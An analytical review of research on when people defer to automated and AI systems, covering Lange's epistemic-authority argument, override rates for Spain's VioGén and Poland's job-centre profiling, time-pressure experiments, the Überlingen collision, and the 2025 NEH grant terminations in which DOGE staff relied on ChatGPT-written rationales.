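*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the idea that people might do best to set their own opinions aside altogether when a system is usually more accurate than they are. A person or system is an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a much better position to know about a subject and can help them find the truth, and they correctly recognise this, as with a doctor and most patients. Lange thinks some AI systems meet a version of this standard and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. They must be reliable but need not have beliefs.

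Lange calls the strictest view of how to treat such a system AI preemptionism. On this view, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a conclusion rather than be added to them. The main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose a system is right about 90% of claims and a caseworker about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 claims in 100, and the system will be right about 27 of those. The caseworker will get 90 claims right if she always follows the system, but only 80 if she follows her own opinion in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

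Lange has three objections to preemptionism, all of which philosophers first raised about human experts and which Lange considers more serious for AI.

- Even a reliable authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered it, and because they cannot see its reasoning, they have no easy way to check.
- People can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, which gives people a reason for doubt. Software often gives no such warning, and it can also influence what information people see in the first place.
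- Someone who gives up her own reasons and receives only a verdict may end up understanding less than before. A doctor who adopts a diagnosis without knowing what it rests on can't explain it, or tell when it has stopped making sense.

The alternative is what Lange calls a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason, often a very weighty one, alongside the user's own. On this view, the user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or when she has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

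The last of these exceptions can make the caseworker more accurate than the system. Suppose that for 5 of the 100 claims, she has a document the software never received, and she disagrees with the software about all five and is right about four. If she overrides it only in those cases, she corrects four errors and adds one, so she gets 93 claims right instead of 90.

It is also the exception most open to abuse. The less skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also had information the algorithm lacked, and using it made their decisions worse. A judge who is alarmed by an out-of-state address could satisfy Lange's condition and still be wrong to override the algorithm. She needs to know whether her additional evidence predicts anything, and most people can't learn that from their own cases. An office could help by telling caseworkers which facts the software uses and how their earlier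 overrides turned out.

Lange argues that this approach keeps experts in practice, since they have to look for reasons to doubt the system. This would have to be tested, because an expert who finds such a reason once in 200 cases may stop looking. Lange's account also concerns what people should believe, so it could justify a caseworker who is convinced by a claim's score that the claim is fraudulent, but not one who is still convinced it is valid and suspends it anyway.

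### How far the systems have improved

Most of this evidence comes from old or simple systems. The hotline's tool dates from 2016, and the bail tool was a points system that the court stopped using in early 2020. Even Lange's paper, from October 2025, relies on a 2024 report for its claim that AI still struggled with competition-level mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success. Where AI has improved this much, a study in which people rightly overrode an older system is a poor guide to whether they should override a new one.

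Better mathematical methods do not necessarily improve bail predictions. Angelova and colleagues found that the points system predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm, which suggests that the available data limited its accuracy more than the method did. Newer systems may gain most by reading material that earlier tools could not use, such as case notes and letters, though much about a defendant's future would remain unpredictable. Reading such material would also remove part of the advantage the hotline staff had over their tool.

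Lange concluded that few current systems qualified as epistemic authorities, because qualifying required sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applied. A more capable model helps with accuracy, but the checks depend mostly on the organisation that uses it, and many offices still rely on software much simpler than the best available.

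### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Critics of automated decisions often cite how rarely officials override them. The best-known figure comes from VioGén, software that Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software uses a weighted sum of the answers to assign one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officials told The New York Times that police accept the result about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024).

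The auditing organisation Eticas gave the same figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and attributed it to a study from 2014, when police were using an earlier version of the questionnaire. Eticas thought it "seems clear" from the figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their agency to it. The figure does not establish this, because careful officers who usually agreed with the software would produce the same result.

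The rules make the rate even harder to interpret. Eticas reports that officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so the rate leaves out cases where an officer thought a score was too high. It might also miss some resistance, because an officer who believes that a woman is in serious danger could answer "yes" to a question about threats when the answer is unclear, and so obtain a higher level without overriding anything.

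Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that VioGén's recommendations bind officers in practice, because officers who have seen "low risk" may interpret the rest of the case in that light, and because the label triggers a standard set of measures. This is a plausible account of how people come to follow a score without being ordered to, but the evidence for it is again largely the 95% figure. If officers do form their opinions around the score, they never reach an independent judgement that they could hide.

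Deaths among women whom VioGén rated as low risk show that the system makes terrible mistakes. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. It is not known whether the officer privately disagreed with the rating. The New York Times found signs that the police had also failed to gather enough information. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police had not interviewed them, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. An officer with incomplete information might have reached the same conclusion without any software.

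The newspaper also examined official reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all such killings since 2007, and the ministry would not release the scores for the rest.) These two ratings covered 83% of active cases, so women with higher ratings made up 17% of cases, but they accounted for 44% of the deaths. They were about four times as likely to be killed, despite receiving more protection. The comparison is rough, since the deaths and the cases come from different years, but it suggests that the ratings help identify women at greater risk and that officers have some reason to accept them.

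Spain's Interior Ministry has defended the system and dismissed Eticas's audit for drawing conclusions from 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The 95% figure, however, did not come from those interviews. In January 2025 the government nevertheless announced a major overhaul, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, abolished the lowest risk category and required police to collect more information about each woman's circumstances, according to Sanz Gallardo. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), asked for another review because three of the last four women murdered in the region had a low-risk rating. Four deaths are too few to judge the new version, and they do not show how often officers now disagree with it.

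Poland had an even lower rate. From 2014, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, pointed out that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. People familiar with the system blamed a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These causes would call for different remedies, but each could produce the same rate. A well-designed questionnaire could also produce it, although Poland's was controversial enough for the government to abandon the system in 2019.

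### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate reveals little. In a hypothetical example, two benefits offices each process 1,000 claims, and in each an official overrides the software 30 times, so both have an override rate of 3%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the official would spot | 60 | 12 |
| Sound outputs she would wrongly contest | 30 | 18 |
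| Total disagreements | 90 | 30 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Disagreements she suppresses | 60 | 0 |

In Office A, the official keeps quiet about two-thirds of her disagreements with the software, while in Office B she acts on all of them. She would spot 60% of the errors in either office, but Office B's software is better and makes fewer. A manager who saw only the 30 overrides from each office could not tell which one had the problem.

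Suppressing disagreement does not always make decisions worse. If the official in Office A acted on all 90 of her disagreements, she would correct 60 errors and introduce 30, which would leave 70 errors. If she acted on only 30, and they were a typical mixture, she would be right about 20 and wrong about 10, which would leave 90 errors. But if she acted on the 30 she was surest of and was right about all of them, 70 errors would again remain. Her silence about the other 60 would not change the total, because she was wrong about half of them.

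Office B is the more surprising case. The official there says exactly what she thinks and makes 26 errors, whereas following the software every time would have led to 20. She resembles most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. Trying to raise her override rate to encourage independent thinking would probably make things worse, though more overriding might help a great deal in Office A.

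To distinguish the offices, someone has to know what the official thought before the software influenced her, for instance from a decision she recorded before seeing its advice. Experimenters already work this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. They argue that agreement with AI cannot measure this, because it does not show how the advice affected a person's decision. In 20 of the studies, people made decisions in several steps, typically by answering, seeing the advice and answering again. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced officials.

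Even a record of the official's first opinion is not enough to detect anticipatory compliance. Suppose she initially wants to pay 60 claims but later suspends them. In 40 of these cases, the score may have led her to look again and change her mind, which is deference and may be reasonable. In the other 20, she may still think the claimant deserves the money, so only in those has she acted against her own judgement. To find them, the office would also have to ask what she believed after she saw the score, and make it safe for her to answer.

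## Whether urgency makes people defer more

A caseworker who would normally read the file behind a score of 82 may suspend the claim without reading it if forty others are waiting. Researchers use "urgency" and "time pressure" to mean several different things. A time limit restricts how long a person has to decide. Urgency framing means telling a person that a matter is urgent, whether or not time is short. High stakes mean that a mistake would have serious consequences, which can be true even when there is plenty of time to decide, such as when deciding whether to approve a new drug.

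### Why a hurried person might skip the check

A small model shows how these affect a caseworker's decision to check a score. Suppose the score has a probability p of being wrong. If she checks the file, she will find the error with probability d and prevent a harm of size L, but checking delays the decision at a cost of D. Checking is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > D

The numbers below are invented, with p fixed at 20%.

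| Situation | Chance of finding the error (d) | Harm prevented (L) | Cost of delay (D) | p × d × L | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 60% | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Half the time to read the file | 30% | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Her manager says the claim is urgent | 60% | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| A mistake would do more harm | 60% | 30 | 1 | 3.6 | Yes |
| A mistake and a delay would both do more harm | 60% | 30 | 4 | 3.6 | No |

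A time limit makes a caseworker's check of the AI's output less likely to succeed. When a manager calls a decision urgent, delay seems more harmful, even if the manager is wrong. High stakes alone are a reason to check more. They encourage deference only if delay is also dangerous, or if they make the caseworker so nervous that she doubts she would spot an error.

Urgency can also make people defer less. Advice takes time to read, and a caseworker who has already made up her mind can save time by ignoring it.

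A time limit does not always make people feel pressed. Peta Masters and colleagues make this point in *Inside Deception*, a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They want software to detect attempts at manipulation, and they propose measuring time pressure as a shortfall:

(time needed − time available) / time needed

A caseworker who needs 20 minutes for a claim but has only 15 faces a 25% shortfall, while a 30-minute limit puts no pressure on her. If her manager says he needs an answer in five minutes, she perceives a 75% shortfall, even if taking all 20 would have no consequences.

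### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

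The researchers measured reliance on the AI by how far each expert's final answer had moved from the first one:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If an expert's first answer is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Keeping the first answer gives 0, and adopting the AI's gives 1. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If the expert and the AI started 20 points apart, the expert would move about 10 points toward the AI without the countdown and about 11 with it.

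Some of this small rise may not be reliance. The formula ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who goes from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% scores 0.25 for moving away from it. People also rarely give the same estimate twice, and the formula counts that ordinary variation as reliance. If the countdown made first estimates more erratic, the score would rise even if nobody relied on the AI any more than before. The average error of unaided estimates did rise under the countdown, from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points.

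Judging by the same figures, the experts seem to have been right to give the AI more weight when rushed. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points when there was no countdown and 12.2 when there was one.

The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The mistakes were larger with the countdown (28 points on average, against 19), but the researchers did not test whether this difference was more than chance because there were so few cases.

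The experts did not seem to lose confidence either. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which analyses the same experiment, reports that their average confidence in their AI-assisted answers was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. The experts had little reason to think that anyone wanted them to agree with the AI, so the result is evidence about deference, not anticipatory compliance.

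### Advice before or after one's own answer

Whether being rushed makes people defer more to an AI seems to depend on when they see its advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw its advice along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

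Half of the 316 participants in the main experiment worked with timers on the screen. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
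| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

Under the timers, over-reliance rose significantly when people saw the AI's advice first (p = 0.008). The researchers describe the rise among people who answered before seeing the advice as marginal. Both increases may be partly due to hurried people making the same mistakes as the AI on their own, since people with no AI also did much worse under the timers.

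Participants who saw the advice first followed more bad advice, but they were only three points less accurate and worked almost twice as fast. That could be worthwhile in an office with a long queue, unless the few extra errors were serious and nobody caught them later.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a less clear result. The same 159 people worked in alternating five-minute blocks with and without timers. With timers, over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Participants who had worked with timers kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared. If offices are similar, a caseworker may keep hurrying after a backlog clears, and a compulsory waiting period might help her less than it would help someone who has never had to rush.

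In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the system's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the system. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only people working without the system. In both experiments, the person and the system together mostly did worse than the system would have done alone.

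It is less certain whether the shorter time made those participants rely on the system more. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) stress that participants agreed with many of the system's incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as one in which reliance fell. Both descriptions can be true, because people can accept a lot of bad advice and still accept less of it when rushed.

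An automated aid does not necessarily offset the accuracy people lose under time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports a similar experiment, in which people judged 90.4% of X-rays correctly under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. They were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Research by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, helps explain why the order matters. When people had already answered, giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance on the AI. A hurried person tends to do whatever is quickest, which means keeping her answer if she has already given one, or accepting the advice if it came first. In the benefits office, the score appears at the top of the file and an override requires an explanation, so a hurried caseworker would be more likely to accept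 the score.

### Less time to look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

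The system improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds. Even so, they did worse on average than the system alone, and its wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy whatever the viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment found no significant effect of time pressure. The researchers suspect the faces were too easy to match, which left little room for the system to help.

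The time limit here applied to viewing the faces, which disappeared before participants answered. Someone who has seen two strangers for two seconds knows little about them, so she has more reason to rely on a system that is right more than nine times in ten than she would if she had studied the photographs. Relying more on the system under a time limit is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgement.

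Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a time limit and a financial penalty separately. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI's opinion and could then revise their answer. They normally earned $0.50 for each correct decision. In one condition they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds, and in another they lost $0.80 for each mistake.

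Accuracy fell under the time limit. Participants also tended to get worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but the type of pressure did not significantly predict either in the statistical models. Greater deference alone does not explain these results, since someone who always followed the AI would have accepted all the good advice. One participant, however, said they simply accepted the AI's answer when there was a time limit.

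People spent about 30 seconds on a review when there was no time limit, but only about 20 seconds when the limit was 30. The average participant had enough time by Masters and colleagues' measure, but still rushed.

### Self-confidence and responsibility

People might also defer under pressure because they trust themselves less. Shajari, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (2026) with 30 computing students and the arcade game Pac-Man. An AI played the game and occasionally asked the student which way to go. In one five-minute round, students could take as long as they liked to answer. In another, the AI ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. Half of the students had the unhurried round first.

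The order made little difference to trust. By the end, 10 of the 15 students who had started without a limit trusted the AI, as did 11 of the 15 who had started with one. But 8 of the 15 who had started with a limit agreed that their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of those who had started without one, a significant difference (p = 0.002).

Every student experienced the time limit and answered the question only after both rounds, so the study compares the order of the rounds and does not show that a time limit lowers self-confidence in general. The researchers could not detect a general drop across all 30 students. Their explanation is that students who got to know the AI without being rushed had a better sense of what their own advice was worth. This is plausible but rests on one question put to two small groups.

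The study also did not measure compliance, because the AI asked the students for advice and gave them none to follow or override. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by about 0.03 on the reliance scale for each point of confidence. If that relationship is causal, even a large loss of confidence would increase reliance only modestly.

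A shorter time limit may also make people feel less responsible. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. Participants rated their responsibility for each decision from −100 to 100. The average was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four. The AI's recommendations had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1.

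People who feel less responsible could be more willing to defer to a recommendation. But these changes are small on a 200-point scale, and the researchers do not report how often participants followed the AI's advice. They also did not find that time pressure significantly changed how often participants attacked.

### Raising the stakes

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, expected people to rely on AI more carefully when more depended on their decisions. In the experiment, 52 participants used simulated X-rays to diagnose computer-generated creatures made of blocks as healthy or diseased. They first decided alone, then saw the same images with recommendations from an AI that was right about 70% of them.

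For 24 participants, the disease was mild and they needed 75% accuracy to earn a £1.50 bonus. For the other 28, it was life-threatening and they needed 90% to be sure of keeping £4.50. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

| Outcome with AI advice | Raised stakes compared with low stakes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the AI was wrong | More | Yes |
| Time per decision | Longer | Yes |
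| Accuracy overall | No clear difference | No |
| Mistakes when the AI was right | No clear difference | No |
| Keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 33%, against 42% | No (p = 0.054) |
| Changing a wrong answer when the AI was right | 67%, against 61% | No (p = 0.51) |
| Trust in the AI | Same median | No (p = 0.23) |

People took longer but were still more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. The effect was small to medium (r = 0.27), and the more specific measures of reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. It is also doubtful that the stakes changed much, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, perhaps because people who agree to diagnose a disease take it seriously whatever the bonus.

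Johnson also found that in the low-stakes group, the odds that a participant kept a correct answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. In the raised-stakes group, this benefit disappeared (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1), but the results do not show that taking longer made participants defer more. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement or wanted to share responsibility with the AI. Alternatively, participants may have taken longer over images they found confusing.

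Financial stakes seem to increase effort more reliably than they improve judgement. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people who could lose $0.80 for a mistake spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their performance hardly changed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that the chance to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, and putting money at stake did not restore it. Money did not significantly increase that willingness among people without AI either, so the AI may not be why the stakes had no effect.

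None of these stakes resembles a caseworker's, because participants could lose only a few dollars or pounds and no real patient or hotel guest depended on them. Johnson also changed the money and the description of the disease together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fear of losing a bonus from those of concern about an imaginary patient.

### Following a robot through smoke

Emergencies combine high stakes, little time and many signals of urgency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency in a university building. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly, taking a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed toward an exit that participants had not used before, although they could have left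 the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly.

In small follow-up tests, the researchers made the robot's failures more obvious. Even when it directed people to a dark room with no visible way out, most did not leave by the way they had entered.

The experiment is striking early evidence that people sometimes keep following a machine after it makes mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about urgency, because every participant experienced the alarm and the smoke. Without a group that received the same directions in calm conditions, it is unclear how much the emergency contributed. Some participants may have suspected that the fire was staged and followed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which would be anticipatory compliance with the researchers. Others may have assumed that a robot marked as an emergency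 guide knew about an exit they did not.

### Pilots and the Überlingen collision

In aviation, following a machine at once can be the right response to an emergency. Most large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually less than a minute before the aircraft would meet. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots train to respond within seconds, without first checking whether the system is right.

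On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude near the German town of Überlingen. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS. The Russian co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had told either aircraft. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

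The Russian crew were under extreme time pressure and deferred to a person over a machine, so urgency does not always make people defer to the machine. It leaves them little time to work out which of two authorities to follow, and they may choose the one they are used to obeying. German investigators found that the rules for when TCAS and a controller disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction.

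A pilot who follows a TCAS instruction is not complying in advance, because the rule requires it. Nor is this automation bias in any troubling sense, because experts decided beforehand, with time to consider the evidence, that TCAS would usually have better information than anyone else in the few seconds available. TCAS also has a narrow task, and the manoeuvre works only if both crews follow its instructions.

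Few decisions in a benefits office meet these conditions. If a caseworker spends an extra hour on a claim, the claimant waits an hour longer, and no other office has to act at the same moment. A manager who wants staff to treat a fraud score like a collision alert would need evidence that an hour's delay does more harm than the errors checking would catch.

### Telling people that a matter is urgent

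No published experiment appears to have varied only the urgency of the wording, for instance by telling half of the participants that a case is urgent while giving everyone the same time, stakes and AI advice. The claim that urgent wording makes people defer to AI is therefore an inference.

The nearest evidence comes from Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, which they present as a study of time pressure. Both groups worked for 20 minutes. The timers gave a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle, turned red when it ran out and then counted into negative numbers, but participants could spend as long as they liked on any puzzle. The difference between the groups was therefore closer to urgency framing than to a time limit. Haduong and Smith's participants rushed with ten seconds to spare, which also suggests that feeling urgency can change how people work when they have enough time. But a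 running timer is harder to ignore than a sentence in an email, and people may doubt a manager who calls everything urgent.

A trial registered for autumn 2026 varies the stakes of a decision but not its urgency, so it will not settle whether urgency makes people defer more. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with and without access to an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Everyone has a fixed time for each picture, and the researchers vary only the penalty for a wrong answer, from $0.125 to $0.375. Data collection was due to end on 7 October, but the registry entry lists no results.

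Urgency framing may matter most because it suggests what a manager wants, an effect these experiments were not designed to test. A caseworker who receives a batch of claims marked "urgent" may conclude that her manager wants it cleared and would not welcome questions about the scores. The deadline itself may be false, a problem that also arises in the 2025 terminations of American humanities grants.

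If a caseworker believes a claim is valid but still suspends it, she is complying in advance with what she thinks her manager wants, and giving her more time would not change her decision. Experiments in which participants solve puzzles about aliens don't test this, because the participants have no manager whose wishes they need to guess. In an office, the evidence would be claims that a caseworker read with time to spare and suspended despite doubting that she should.

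## The 2025 humanities grant terminations

In April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients learned that they had lost grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency. The grants were worth over $100 million, and two government employees had used ChatGPT to help choose which ones to cut. A lawsuit over the cuts forced officials to hand over their emails and testify about what they had believed. Such evidence is rare, because offices seldom keep records of what officials privately thought when they went along with a decision.

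Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, reconstructed the events from this evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). She decided the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, on 7 May 2026.

### From executive orders to a spreadsheet

NEH normally puts applications through several layers of expert review before its chairman decides, and it rarely terminates a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

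On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI] as far as the law allowed, and to identify those who had received such funding since January 2021. On 26 February another order told agency heads to start reviewing all their grants immediately and finish within 30 days. They were to consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the Executive Office of the President, but the orders left the decisions to the agency heads.

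NEH's chief information officer directed staff to rate every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its relation to DEI and similar subjects. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to find grants that NEH might terminate.

The staff were instructed to review the grants, so the review itself was not anticipatory compliance. Their ratings could still have been, for instance if they marked a borderline project "high" because they expected the administration to dislike it. There is no direct evidence that they did this, and they marked some grants "not applicable", which suggests they were not flagging everything they could.

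On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings the next day.

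Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026).

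McMahon's examples show how little it took to get a "Yes":

| Project | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| An edition of surviving laws from classical Rome | Yes | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
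| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city codes | Yes | The industry persuaded officials to favour plastics |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises the veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

Fox copied the answers word for word into his spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he marked all the grants that the staff had flagged as involving DEI, without keeping the degrees the staff had assigned. The combined lists went to McDonald, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

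### "Pressure from the top"

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that they needed a plan for the final terminations by the next morning. "We're getting pressure from the top on this," he added. He said that he and Cavanaugh would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, "but let us know if you're no longer interested".

Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House or its budget office. He called the message a "time pressure tactic". He said DOGE generally tried to act quickly to stop government employees from "dragging their feet" on cancellations, and the work at NEH had already taken two or three weeks.

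Fox's message used urgency framing, but there had also been a real time limit, the 30 days in the president's order, which ran out on 28 March, three days before the message. McDonald therefore had some reason to find the message plausible, even though the pressure it described did not exist.

The message's effect is hard to judge. McDonald still objected to some of the cancellations the next day. The message may have convinced him that further resistance was useless, but the remark about being "no longer interested" reads like a threat and could have done that without any deadline. Experiments on time pressure mostly concern people who are too rushed to notice a mistake, but McDonald had noticed problems with the list, and more time would not have given him more power over Fox.

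The hurry may have mattered more when DOGE was choosing the grants. One person spending half an hour on each of 1,162 applications would have needed more than 14 weeks. ChatGPT allowed Fox to put a reason beside each grant without reading any of them. But Fox and Cavanaugh largely set this pace themselves, so their haste is weak evidence that urgency made them defer to ChatGPT.

### The chairman's objections

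In an email of 1 April, McDonald argued that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the "DEI Rationale" made clear that a project had no DEI component, but he conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

Fox carried out most of the terminations on 2 April. DOGE drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from outside NEH's email system. The letters called the terminations "an urgent priority for the administration" and said that exceptional circumstances made the usual notice impossible.

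DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. It cancelled roughly 97% of the grants from the Biden years, leaving only about 40. Most of the remaining grants funded archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, because of what McDonald had written in April and because he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not.

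ACLS describes the list of surviving grants as a spreadsheet in which McDonald and Wolfson recommended grants to keep. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list. If McDonald and Wolfson knew this, they may have left out grants they thought worth keeping because they expected DOGE to refuse them. That would be anticipatory compliance by the agency's leaders, with DOGE as the authority. But McDonald could not say why certain grants were on the list, which suggests that he had not freely chosen all of them.

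### Who obeyed whom

McDonald did not know that an AI was involved, so he was not deferring to one. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate, and he disagreed with several of the rationales when lawyers showed them to him. By the time he testified, he had good reason to distance himself from the process, but his 1 April email shows that he already had doubts then.

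NEH's chairman gave way to Fox and Cavanaugh, although Congress had put him in charge of the agency's grants and DOGE could only advise him. No order bound him, but he hardly had to anticipate anything, because Fox and Cavanaugh had told him what they wanted. He also did not hide his disagreement. The case is closer to ordinary obedience, although the people he obeyed lacked the authority they claimed.

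Fox and Cavanaugh seem more likely to have followed ChatGPT's output. The government could not name a case in which Fox disagreed with one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales and let the grant continue.

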